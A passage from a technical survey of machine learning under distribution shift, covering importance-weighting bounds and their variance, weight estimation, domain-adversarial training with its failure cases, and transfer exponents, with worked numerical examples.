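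Some of the same researchers studied neural networks in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025), but large deep networks are far beyond the classes covered here. The 2026 results do cover a small network with one hidden layer of ten threshold units, because it can be written as a decision tree of depth 10 with 1,024 leaves that tests one halfspace at each node. For trees of depth t and size s on Gaussian inputs, the polynomials have degree about t⁴s²/ε². For this network with ε = 0.1, the degree is about 10^12, and the running time is d raised to roughly that power. Goldwasser and colleagues used a small convolutional network in their letter experiment, but their theorem assumes an exact search over the class, which training a network does not provide.

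## Importance weighting under covariate shift and its variance

The learners in the last section use unlabelled target inputs to decide whether to predict. Importance weighting uses them to change how much each source example counts in training. The importance weight of an input is its target density divided by its source density,

w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x),

so an input that is twice as common in the target as in the source counts double.

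### Why the weighted source loss is unbiased

Let ℓ_h(x) be the expected loss of a model h at input x, averaged over the possible labels of x. Then

err_T(h) = ∫ p_T(x)·ℓ_h(x) dx = ∫ p_S(x)·w(x)·ℓ_h(x) dx = E_S[ w(x)·L(h(x), y) ].

For any fixed model, the average weighted loss on a source sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the model's target error. The derivation requires covariate shift, which ensures that ℓ_h is the same function on source and target, and coverage, which means that the source density is positive wherever the target density is. Without coverage, the second integral leaves out part of the first.

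In the running example, with source [0, 1] and target [0.5, 1], the weight is 0 below 0.5 and 2 above it. The source error of h_0.65 is 0.05, all of it above 0.5, so weighting doubles it to 0.10, which equals the target error.

In the reverse direction, the weight is 0.5 on [0.5, 1] and infinite below 0.5, where the source has no inputs. If the true threshold is 0.2, h_0.5 has weighted source error 0 and target error 0.3. Someone who knew the exact weights could detect the problem, because they average 0.5 on the source when they should average 1.

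The identity contains neither a divergence nor λ. Under the two conditions, the source labels determine the label probabilities on the whole target, and the remaining difficulty is the variance of the estimate.

### Bounds for known weights

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) analyse this variance in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, assuming that the learner knows the weights. Suppose first that the loss is between 0 and 1 and no weight exceeds M, the reciprocal of the weight ratio C from the section on impossibility. The weighted loss then lies between 0 and M, so the margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality grows by a factor of M. With M = 2, the margin for the first section's grid of 1,001 thresholds and 10,000 examples doubles from 0.023 to 0.046.

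Hoeffding's inequality uses only the largest possible value, which is wasteful if large weights are rare. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance, which is at most the second moment of the weights, V = E_S[w²]. For a finite class and m source examples, it implies that with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

err_T(h) ≤ weighted source error of h + 2M·(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(3m) + √( 2V·(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m ).

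Suppose one source input in 10,000 has weight 100 and all others have weight about 0.99. Then V is about 2. With the same grid and sample size as before, Hoeffding's inequality gives a vacuous margin of 2.3, while the two added terms here sum to 0.13.

The second moment of the weights, V, also measures how far apart the source and target distributions are, because the Rényi divergence of order 2 is D₂(T‖S) = ln V. When the two distributions are identical, V is 1 and the divergence is 0. The weights average 1 on the source, so their variance there is V − 1.

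**Unbounded weights.** For most familiar pairs of distributions, no finite M bounds the weights. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (Shalizi, 2012) gives the example of two Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0 and 0.05. Their total variation distance is only 0.02, but the weight, exp(0.05x − 0.00125), grows without limit as x increases. It does not reach 2 until x is almost 14 standard deviations above the source mean, where practically no input from either distribution falls. The second moment of the weight is 1.0025.

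Cortes and colleagues prove that a finite second moment is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

err_T(h) ≤ weighted source error of h + 2^(5/4)·√V·( (p·ln(2em/p) + ln(4/δ))/m )^(3/8).

Here p is the pseudo-dimension, an extension of VC dimension to real-valued functions, and the theorem assumes that no weight is zero. The proof divides each model's deviation by the square root of the second moment of its weighted loss, much as a z-score divides by a standard deviation. For thresholds on Shalizi's two Gaussians, with p = 1, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.21. Because the exponent is 3/8 rather than the usual 1/2, halving this term takes about six times as much data instead of four times. A less readable version of the theorem converges faster.

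**The lower bound.** Cortes and colleagues also show that the dependence on V is partly unavoidable. Suppose that M is finite, that m is at least M²/(V − 1), and that H contains a model that is wrong on every input. Then, with at least a fixed positive probability that does not depend on m, the weighted estimate for some model in H is off by at least

√( (V − 1)/(4m) ).

A model that is always wrong shows why, since its target error is 1 but its weighted source error is the average weight in the sample, which has standard deviation √((V − 1)/m). This result limits the accuracy of the weighted estimate, but another method might still learn from less data.

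### How much a weighted sample is worth

The variance of a weighted average is at most V/m, so m weighted source examples are about as informative as m/V target examples. In the running example, V = ½·2² = 2, so the weighted sample is as informative as a target sample half its size. This is because half the source examples have weight 0 and contribute nothing to the average.

Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, study the usual estimate of this fraction,

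(Σ w_i)² / (m·Σ w_i²),

which converges to 1/V as the sample grows. They prove that adding features can never raise 1/V. With independent features, the second moments multiply. If source and target are Gaussians with variance 1 in every coordinate and the means differ by μ in each of d coordinates, then V = exp(dμ²).

| Source | Target | Largest weight | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | Uniform on [0.5, 1] | 2 | 2 |
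| Gaussian, 1 feature | Mean shifted by 0.5 | Infinite | 1.28 |
| Gaussian, 100 features | Each mean shifted by 0.5 | Infinite | 7 × 10^10 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 10 | Standard deviation 1 | 10 | 7.1 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 10 | Infinite | Infinite |

In the third row, 10,000 source examples are equivalent to about a ten-millionth of one target example. The sample formula cannot show this because it never gives an effective size below one. So although a low value is a warning, a moderate value in high dimensions is weak evidence that the weights are harmless.

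The last two rows differ only in which distribution is the source. For two Gaussians with mean zero, let r be the target variance divided by the source variance. Then V = 1/√(r(2 − r)) when r is below 2, and V is infinite when r is 2 or more. More generally, *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) shows that when r exceeds 1, the weights' moment of order α is finite only for α < r/(r − 1). In the last row that limit is 1.01, so almost no moment of higher order than the mean is finite.

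A sample of 10,000 from the source in that last row usually contains no input more than 4.3 from the centre. Two-thirds of target inputs lie beyond that distance, so the sample misses most of the target even though the source distribution covers all of it in principle. Cortes and colleagues calculate that the most extreme point in a sample of size m has a weight of order m^0.99, so a few points dominate the choice of model.

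They also tested both sides of the limit in two dimensions. The source and target were each a mixture of two Gaussians, and the learner chose among lines tangent to the unit circle. When the source standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's (r = 1.78), weighted learning converged fairly quickly. When it was 0.3 times the target's (r = 11), the error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 examples.

### Accepting bias to reduce variance

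**Clipping** replaces every weight above a threshold θ with θ. This lowers the estimated error by at most the average amount cut from the weights. Suppose the source and target are Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0 and 2, so V is about 55. Clipping at 10 reduces the second moment to 3.3 and introduces a bias of up to 0.28. With 100 examples, the upper bound on the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 0.74 to 0.18, which may justify the bias. With 10,000 examples, it falls only from 0.07 to 0.02, so the bias can easily outweigh the reduction. The best threshold therefore rises with the sample size.

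In the experiment with ratio 0.75, clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. Cortes and colleagues expect clipping to help less when large weights are correct than when they come from estimation error. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) proves that kernel ridge regression can converge faster with a well-chosen limit on the weights than with the exact weights.

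**Flattening** groups examples with similar weights and gives each example its group's average weight. Using a single group is the same as unweighted training, and putting each example in its own group keeps the original weights. Cortes and colleagues chose the number of groups by cross-validation, and in the same experiment their learner converged faster with the flattened weights than with the exact ones.

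**Self-normalising** divides each weight by the sum of all weights in the sample, so the new weights add up to 1. This makes the estimate slightly biased but removes the effect of chance variation in the total. The always-wrong model, for example, gets an estimated error of exactly 1. Without regularisation, normalising doesn't change which model is chosen, because it divides every model's estimate by the same number. It can hide a lack of coverage, however. If the source is uniform on [0.5, 1] and the target is uniform on [0, 1], the average weight is 0.5 because the source misses half the target. Normalising raises that average to 1, although the same half is missing. If the distributions are very far apart, a single example can still receive nearly all the weight.

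### What estimating the weights adds

In practice the learner has to estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs. Using the estimated weights ŵ in place of the true weights w biases the estimate of target error by E_S[(w − ŵ)·L], which is at most E_S|w − ŵ| for losses between 0 and 1. More labelled data do not reduce this bias.

A learner that doesn't know the true weights may need many more examples, even when those weights are small. In the earlier task with a million possible inputs and a single target label, the true weights are 0 and 2. A learner that knew them would need only one source example with weight 2 to find that label, rather than hundreds of examples.

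One common way to estimate the weights uses a domain classifier, like the one that estimates the divergence. If the source and target samples are the same size, the estimated weight of an input is q/(1 − q), where q is the classifier's probability that the input came from the target. Kernel mean matching instead chooses weights that make the weighted average of the source features match the average of the target features.

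Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, compared kernel mean matching with weights based on counts within clusters of similar inputs. For kernel-based methods, they bounded the extra error from using cluster counts by a term that shrinks roughly like 1/√n₀, where n₀ is the number of unlabelled inputs that match the rarest training example. They also tested both methods on nine regression data sets with artificially biased samples. Exact weights and cluster weights both gave lower average error than no weights on all nine, but kernel mean matching gave higher error than no weights on four. Because they chose biases for which exact weights helped most, the experiment shows how much estimated weights can help when weighting is useful, but doesn't show how often it is useful.

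Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, give algorithms with guarantees for the whole procedure, including weight estimation. The algorithms estimate the target average of any bounded function to within ε, which covers the target error of a fixed model. For two nearby Gaussians in d dimensions, on the order of d²/ε² examples suffice.

Adil and Błasiok prove that estimating the two densities separately and dividing them works if the learner drops all examples with an estimated weight above some B and at most a fraction ε of target inputs have a true weight above B/4. The estimate of the source density must then be accurate to within about ε/B in total variation. Many researchers had thought this method unwise because a small error in the source density can cause a large error in the ratio. Adil and Błasiok also give the first such guarantee for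 logistic regression as a weight estimator, when both distributions belong to the same exponential family, such as Gaussians. That guarantee takes about B⁴D/ε⁸ examples, where D is the number of parameters. For B = 2, D = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 16 billion examples, ignoring constant factors.

**Unbounded ratios.** Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, treat the case where the true weights have no upper limit. They first estimate the ratio of the target density to a mixture of both densities,

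φ = w/(αw + 1 − α),

which never exceeds 1/α. Then they truncate the estimate and convert it back into a weight. With α = ½, weights of 9 and 99 correspond to φ = 1.8 and φ = 1.98, so near the upper limit of 2 a tiny error in φ becomes a huge error in w. The truncation prevents this. If the weights have a finite moment of order above 2 and the density ratio φ is smooth enough, the resulting regression method converges at a nearly optimal rate over a range of smoothness levels. Widening this range takes more unlabelled data.

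*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) trains a neural network to estimate the importance weights. Training forces the weights to average 1 on the source and to reproduce chosen target averages, and it penalises a large second moment. The paper also gives a bound on target error that holds at all sample sizes above a minimum, so a user can look at the results before deciding when to stop. On real tabular data, the method had lower target error than unweighted training and older ratio estimators. A simpler version of the bound, for one fixed sample size, failed its coverage test once. How often it held across different splits of the data varied with the size of the shift in labels, which the weights cannot correct.

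**Fewer dimensions.** Weights must account for every change in the inputs, including changes in features unrelated to the label. If only two of the 100 shifted features in the table affect the label, weighting on those two alone reduces V from 7 × 10^10 to 1.65. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) learns a low-dimensional representation from source labels and estimates the weights there. For smoothness β and k dimensions, its bound on excess error falls like n^(−β/(2β + k)), up to logarithmic factors. With β = 2, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data for k = 5 and about 4.5 × 10^15 times as much for k = 100.

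This rate assumes that the representation keeps everything relevant to the label in both distributions. If the source contains a shortcut that always agrees with the label, we cannot verify this assumption from source labels. Weighting cannot restore a feature that the representation has discarded.

### When weighting is unnecessary

If a model in the class gives the best possible prediction at every input, it also has the lowest expected loss under any weighting. Weights then add variance without changing the model the learner converges to. Gogolashvili and colleagues trace this result for parametric models to Shimodaira (2000), who also showed that weighting matters when the class does not contain the true model.

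For example, suppose y = x² and the learner fits straight lines with squared loss. On the source [0, 1] the best line has slope 1, and on the target [0.5, 1] it has slope 1.5. The source line has an error of 0.0056 on the target, 16 times that of the target line. As data grow, weighted training approaches the target line, while unweighted training approaches the source line. If the class also contained quadratic functions, both methods would approach y = x².

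Flexible models are more likely to contain a good approximation to the true function, which reduces the need for weighting but does not always remove it. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that kernel ridge regression converges to a function that depends on the weights whenever the true function lies outside the model class. When the true function is in the class, *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) shows that unweighted kernel methods learn at the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the weights are bounded. If only the weights' second moment is bounded, unweighted learning still converges to the true function, but more slowly than a weighted method can.

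### Neural networks that ignore their weights

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs while giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) they had no clear relation to the share of test images labelled as dogs. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Removing examples from one class did change the predictions.

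The usual loss function explains much of this. Let z be an example's margin, meaning how strongly the network favours the correct label. For large z the logistic loss is close to e^(−z), and a weight w turns it into

w·e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w)).

A weight of 256 thus has the same effect as lowering the margin by 5.5. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, further training keeps increasing all the margins, and a fixed difference of 5.5 matters less and less. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that for linear classifiers on separable data, the boundary approaches the one with the largest minimum margin whatever the weights are. The distance from that boundary shrinks only like 1/ln t after t steps, so weights can still affect training that stops early. Weights also have a lasting effect when no classifier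 in the class can separate the data.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) uses a loss that falls like 1/z^α for large margins z. A weight then rescales the margin instead of shifting it, and the weight's effect does not fade as margins grow. In the paper's experiments with neural networks, accuracy under shift was up to 9% higher than with a weighted version of the usual loss.

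Changing the weights during training does not solve the problem by itself. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) study methods that keep raising the weight of examples the model gets wrong. For squared loss, they prove that very wide networks trained this way end up making almost the same predictions as unweighted ones, provided the weights settle at positive values and the learning rate is small. The reason is clearest for linear models with more parameters than examples, where every training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one total combination fits all the labels, whatever the weights. Regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

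These results describe long training, but people do not always train networks that long. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of extreme weights on BERT, a language model typically fine-tuned for three or four epochs, took more than 100 epochs to level off. Their experiments also weighted whole classes, which corrects for label shift. There is less direct evidence on covariate shift. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, found little difference in test accuracy between its three covariate-shift experiments, but its data may have been unsuitable for these experiments.

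## When making source and target look alike raises target error

Importance weighting cannot help with target inputs that the source never produces. For example, reweighting black-and-white images of digits cannot make up for a lack of digits on coloured backgrounds. Another approach is to learn an invariant representation, which is a feature map g whose outputs have the same distribution on source and target. A label predictor trained on source features is then applied only to familiar features on the target, but the same feature may need a different label there.

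### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, train three networks together: a feature network g, a label predictor f and a domain classifier. Each training step works as follows:

1. The feature network processes a batch made up half of labelled source examples and half of unlabelled target inputs.
2. The label predictor predicts the source labels. Its parameters and those of g change to reduce its loss.
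3. The domain classifier predicts from the features whether each input came from the source or the target. Its parameters change to reduce its loss.
4. The parameters of g also change to increase the domain classifier's loss.

A gradient reversal layer between g and the domain classifier implements the last step. It passes features forward unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradient during backpropagation, so ordinary gradient descent can train all three networks at once. After training, labeling target inputs requires only g and f. The combined network is called a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN).

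For learned features, the λ bound becomes

err_T(f∘g) ≤ err_S(f∘g) + ½ d_FΔF(g(S), g(T)) + λ_g.

Here f∘g is the model that applies g and then f, F is the class of label predictors, and g(S) and g(T) are the two feature distributions. λ_g is the smallest sum of source and target error that any predictor in F can reach with these features. Training reduces the source error and an estimate of the divergence, but it cannot control λ_g, which depends on target labels.

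Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, prove that fixing g cannot raise the divergence or lower λ. The models that use a given g are a subset of those the networks can represent, so this is the earlier trade-off between larger and smaller classes. Alignment may therefore reduce the divergence while raising λ_g by as much or more.

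In practice, the method often works. Ganin and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Source | Target | No adaptation | DANN | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | MNIST-M (the same digits blended into colour photos) | 52% | 77% | 96% |
| Synthetic digits | SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 87% | 91% | 92% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 55% | 74% | 99% |
| Synthetic traffic signs | Real traffic signs | 79% | 89% | 100% |

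From MNIST to SVHN, however, accuracy was about 25% with or without adaptation. On Amazon reviews, adding the domain classifier to a small network raised average accuracy across twelve pairs of product types by only 0.2 percentage points.

A denoising autoencoder, which learns features by reconstructing reviews from corrupted copies, helped much more. Its features raised the average accuracy of the same network without a domain classifier from 76.1% to 80.3%, even though they made the product types easier to tell apart. This is consistent with the λ bound, since better features can lower the source error or λ_g while the divergence rises.

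### Perfect alignment with reversed labels

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) gives an example in which alignment raises λ from 0 to 1. The source is uniform on (−1, 0), with label 1 above −1/2. The target is uniform on (1, 2), with label 1 below 3/2. A model that assigns label 1 only between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors on either domain.

Now let g add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both feature distributions become uniform on (0, 1), so no domain classifier can do better than chance. But the features with label 1 are those above 1/2 in the source and those below 1/2 in the target. Any label a predictor gives a feature is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the predictor's source and target errors sum to 1, and a predictor with no source errors is wrong on every target input.

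| Models that assign label 1 on an interval | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Half the divergence | 1 | 0 |
| λ | 0 | 1 |

The bound is vacuous both before and after alignment, but this is easier to see before alignment, when the divergence is large. After alignment, the source error and the divergence can both be 0 while the target error is 1.

Setting g(x) = 2 − x on target inputs instead would have worked. The target features are again uniform on (0, 1), but label 1 now belongs to features above 1/2 in both domains. The two maps give the same training losses, so minimizing those losses does not favor the map that works.

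In an example from Johansson and colleagues, inputs have two features and lie in a square centred at the origin. The label is 1 when the second feature is positive. The source covers the upper-left and lower-right quarters of the square, and the target covers the other two. In the source, a negative first feature always goes with label 1, so either feature predicts the label perfectly. Each feature on its own has the same distribution in both domains, but keeping both would let a domain classifier separate source from target, so alignment requires dropping one. If g drops the second feature, a predictor that makes no errors on the source misclassifies every target point.

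### A lower bound when label proportions differ

In the first example, half the labels are 1 in each domain. Zhao and colleagues also prove that alignment must cause errors when the label proportions differ enough between the domains.

They measure this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a fair coin toss decides which of two distributions a sample comes from, the divergence is the number of bits the sample gives, on average, about the toss. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, obeys the triangle inequality.

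Let D_Y be this distance between the source and target labels, and D_Z the distance between the source and target features. If D_Y is at least D_Z, every predictor that uses the features satisfies

err_S + err_T ≥ ½(D_Y − D_Z)².

The proof has four steps:

1. The predictions depend on the input only through the features, so they reveal no more about the domain than the features do. The distance between source and target predictions is therefore at most D_Z.
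2. In each domain, the true and predicted proportions of label 1 differ by at most the error. Since the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds total variation, the distance between true and predicted labels is at most the square root of the error.
3. By the triangle inequality, D_Y ≤ √err_S + D_Z + √err_T.
4. The sum √err_S + √err_T is at most √(2(err_S + err_T)). Substituting this and squaring gives the result.

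Suppose half the source labels and 90% of the target labels are 1. The divergence between the two label distributions is 0.147, so under perfect alignment the source and target errors sum to at least 0.147/2, or about 0.07.

A simpler argument gives a much stronger result. Under perfect alignment, any predictor assigns label 1 to the same fraction p of inputs in both domains. The true fractions are 0.5 in the source and 0.9 in the target, so the predictor's source error is at least |p − 0.5| and its target error is at least |p − 0.9|. The two errors therefore sum to at least 0.4, and a predictor with zero source error has a target error of at least 0.4. For imperfect alignment, by the same reasoning, the errors sum to at least the gap in label proportions minus the total variation distance between the source and target feature distributions.

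In the running example, with source [0, 1] and target [0.5, 1], label 1 has probability 0.6 in the source and 0.2 in the target. If the features are perfectly aligned, the source and target errors again sum to at least 0.4, although h_0.6 makes no errors on the original inputs.

The lower bound still applies when source and target use separate feature networks, because the proof uses only the resulting feature distributions. Alignment can still fail when source and target have equal label proportions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is 0 on their own counterexample, where the source and target errors sum to 1.

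### The digit experiments

To test the theory, Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four transfers among MNIST, SVHN and USPS, another set of handwritten digits. The three data sets contain the ten digits in different proportions. They converted all images to 16 × 16 greyscale and used the same small convolutional network throughout. Target accuracy rose quickly in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined while source training accuracy kept rising. The effect was stronger when they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and used all of USPS as the target.

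This pattern fits the lower bound, but a network can also lose target accuracy by overfitting to the source. Ganin and colleagues saw a slight decline of this kind on photographs of office objects, and the decline was much larger when they switched off the domain classifier. Zhao and colleagues plotted accuracy without adaptation as a single horizontal line, so their curves do not show whether an unaligned network would also have lost accuracy.

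Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) provide a better test in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. They kept only 30% of the source examples from half the digit classes and compared DANN with versions that correct for the difference in label proportions.

| Method on the unbalanced digits | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.7% |
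| DANN | 83.2% |
| DANN, with classes reweighted for the label predictor only | 84.5% |
| DANN, with classes reweighted for the domain classifier only | 94.4% |

Changing only what the domain classifier compares removed most of DANN's remaining errors, so much of the problem came from aligning the wrong class proportions. DANN's accuracy also fell after a few epochs, while the fully reweighted versions kept improving. Even without reweighting, though, DANN did better than no adaptation.

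### Generalized label shift

The reweighting assumes generalized label shift, which means that for each label, the features have the same distribution in source and target, though the label proportions may differ. Ordinary label shift makes the same assumption about the original inputs, which is unrealistic when, for example, the source images are synthetic and the target images are real.

If the assumption holds, a predictor has the same error rate on each class in both domains. Its overall error in either domain is a weighted average of these rates, so

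err_S + err_T ≤ 2 × (the largest source error rate on any class).

For example, if the predictor is wrong on at most 2% of each class in the source, the two errors sum to at most 0.04, whatever the label proportions.

The method weights each source example by its class's target frequency divided by its source frequency, so that it can align features without forcing the label proportions to match. The learner can estimate these weights without target labels. Suppose the source is split evenly between two classes, and the predictor is right on 90% of each. If it assigns label 1 to 82% of target inputs, the true proportion q of label 1 must satisfy 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.82, so q = 0.9. The weights are then 1.8 for label 1 and 0.2 for label 0. Tachet des Combes and colleagues update these estimates after every epoch.

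They tested the method on 100 transfers between MNIST and USPS with different subsets of the digits. It beat DANN on all 100, by 6.55 percentage points on average, and the gain tended to grow with the difference in label proportions between source and target. On four standard data sets, the average gains were between 1.2 and 2.7 points. All these figures use the best target accuracy each run reached during training, which a user couldn't identify without target labels.

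Matching the reweighted features does not guarantee generalized label shift. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, the source and target have the same label proportions, so all weights are 1 and reweighting has no effect. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching is enough if each class occupies its own region of feature space and that region is the same in both domains. The learner cannot check this condition without target labels.

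Wrong weights can also persist after re-estimation. Suppose they lead the feature network to place 90% of target inputs among the source examples with label 1. A predictor with no source errors then assigns label 1 to 90% of the target, so the next estimate of label 1's share is again 90%, whatever the true proportion.

### Relaxed alignment and lost information

Johansson and colleagues argue that matching the two distributions is often stricter than necessary. It can be enough for source features to cover the target features. For classification error, their bound is

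err_T(f∘g) ≤ weighted source error + support gap + η.

The weights equal the importance weights of the features where the source density is at least a chosen ε, and 1 elsewhere. The support gap is how much target probability exceeds source probability where the source density is below ε.

In the running example with the original inputs as features, the source density is 1 everywhere, so the support gap is 0 for any ε up to 1. η is also 0, so the bound for h_0.62 is 0.04, which equals its target error. The λ bound was 0.52. With source and target swapped, the support gap is 0.5.

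The term η measures the harm from features that need different labels in the two domains. It is the expected loss on target inputs when labels follow the target's label probabilities given the features, minus the expected loss on the same inputs when labels follow the source's probabilities. Like λ_g, η depends on target labels. In the counterexample, η is 1 for the predictor with no source errors.

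Under covariate shift, η is 0 if g is invertible, meaning that the features determine the input. But if the source inputs do not cover some target inputs, an invertible map cannot change that. Johansson and colleagues suggest training g to retain enough information to approximately reconstruct its input, which should keep η small without requiring g to be exactly invertible.

Another experiment tested DANN on a task where the source already covers the target. The source was all of MNIST, and the target was MNIST with more and more digits removed. Target error rose steadily as the label proportions moved apart. With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped when the label proportions differed only slightly, but as the difference grew it eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

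They then froze the features and trained a new label predictor with target labels. This predictor was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on the target. The features had therefore kept the information needed to classify target digits, but a predictor fitted to source features did not suit the target features. So λ_g can be large even when a different predictor would do well on the target.

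### Does alignment still help large pretrained models?

Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, say it is unclear how much learned features raise λ in practice. Most experiments measure only accuracy, and the benefit of alignment in those experiments depends strongly on pretraining.

In Ganin and colleagues' office-object experiments, DANN started from a pretrained network and raised accuracy from 64% to 73% on the hardest transfer. But *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation* (2021) found that DANN lowered average accuracy on the same data set when the network was pretrained. *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (2022) found that a newer pretrained network without adaptation outperformed existing adaptation methods that used older networks. Adaptation can still improve a better network,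 though usually by less. In *UDA-Bench* (2024), the relative gain from the best methods on one transfer fell from 18% with ResNet-50, an older image network, to 8% with the newer Swin.

The literature review in *PAS* (2026) also concludes that no method is consistently best with modern pretrained networks and that adaptation sometimes lowers accuracy. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that its method has the clearest advantage when training starts from scratch. With pretraining, a comparison model based on the ViT-B transformer beat it in all the single-source tests. However, pretraining does not always replace adaptation. *PAS* cites a study of transfer from synthetic to real images in which, without pretraining, no adaptation method beat source-only training.

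Several recent methods use a large pretrained model to guide the alignment. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Cheon, Balasubramanian and Rameau, 2026) uses features from the vision model DINOv3 to build a reference point for each class. This improved segmentation scores by 1.3 and 1.4 points over strong adaptation methods on two transfers from synthetic to real street scenes. The comparison does not show how much adaptation improves on fine-tuning the same pretrained model on source data alone.

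*Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) trains a smaller network to match the features that a frozen DINOv2 model produces for each source and target image. Matching features image by image does not force the two domains to have the same feature distribution, so the features can still reflect different proportions of objects in each domain, and the lower bound need not imply any error.

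## Transfer exponents and the best achievable rates

Hanneke and Kpotufe argue that additive bounds such as the λ bound are often far too pessimistic. These bounds suggest that target error cannot fall below the divergence, no matter how much source data the learner has.

In the running example, with source [0, 1], target [0.5, 1] and true threshold 0.6, half the divergence is 0.5. Suppose the learner sets its threshold at the smallest source input with label 0. With 10,000 examples, its expected source error is about 0.0001 and its expected target error about 0.0002. The gap between the two errors shrinks as the learner improves, but the divergence stays the same.

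### The transfer exponent

Let ex_S(h) and ex_T(h) be the excess errors of h on source and target. A number ρ > 0 is a transfer exponent if there is a constant C such that every h in H satisfies

ex_T(h)^ρ ≤ C·ex_S(h).

A smaller ρ means better transfer. With C = 1, a source excess error of 0.0001 guarantees a target excess error of at most 0.0001 for ρ = 1, 0.01 for ρ = 2 and 0.1 for ρ = 4. For any finite ρ, this bound goes to 0 as the source excess error does.

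The basic theory assumes that one model, h*, has the lowest error in H on both distributions. Label probabilities may differ between source and target as long as h* is still the best model on both. Covariate shift does not guarantee a shared best model. In the earlier example where y = x² and the models are lines, the best slope is 1 on the source and 1.5 on the target.

In the running example, target error is at most twice source error for every threshold, so ρ = 1 with C = 2. The 10,000 source examples are about as useful as 5,000 target examples.

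In the reverse direction, with source [0.5, 1] and target [0, 1], ρ depends on the true threshold. If the true threshold is 0.6, every threshold below 0.5 has source error 0.2, so a modest source sample rules them all out. For the remaining thresholds, target error is half the source error. Again ρ = 1, and each source example is worth about two target examples because the source has twice as much data around 0.6. The constant C grows as the true threshold approaches the edge of the source, from 3 at 0.6 to 25.5 at 0.51. If the true threshold is 0.2, h_0.5 has source error 0 and target error 0.3, so no finite ρ exists.

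The exponent depends on how quickly the source data thin out near the true boundary. Suppose the correct label is 0 on all of [0, 1], so h_0 is perfect. Let one distribution be uniform and the other have density 2x, which falls to 0 at the boundary. The model h_t has error t on the uniform distribution and t² on the other. The table gives the expected target error when the learner sets its threshold at the smallest of 10,000 inputs.

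| Source | Target | ρ | Trained on source | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density 2x | Uniform | 2 | 0.009 | 0.0001 |
| Uniform | Density 2x | 1/2 | 0.00000002 | 0.0001 |

Half the HΔH-divergence is 0.25 in both rows, so it does not reflect this asymmetry. In the second row, source data are more useful than target data, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call super-transfer. Super-transfer can also happen when source labels are less noisy, for instance because they come from a controlled laboratory. Restricting the divergence to models with low source error does not fully solve the problem. In the second row, models with source error up to 0.0001 have target errors up to 0.00000001, but the localized divergence is still about 0.0001, so the bound is far above the true target error.

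Source and target need not overlap. Let the source inputs lie on a sphere around the origin and the target inputs on a larger one, and let H contain the linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. If the same classifier is correct on both spheres, every classifier in H has the same error on both, so ρ = 1 with C = 1, even though importance weighting is impossible because the spheres don't overlap.

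Hanneke and Kpotufe also define a marginal transfer exponent γ, which compares how often models disagree with h*:

Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h*(x)]^γ ≤ C·Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h*(x)].

This version does not involve target labels, so it suits decisions a learner must make from unlabelled target inputs. Without label noise, γ and ρ are equal.

### The lower bound

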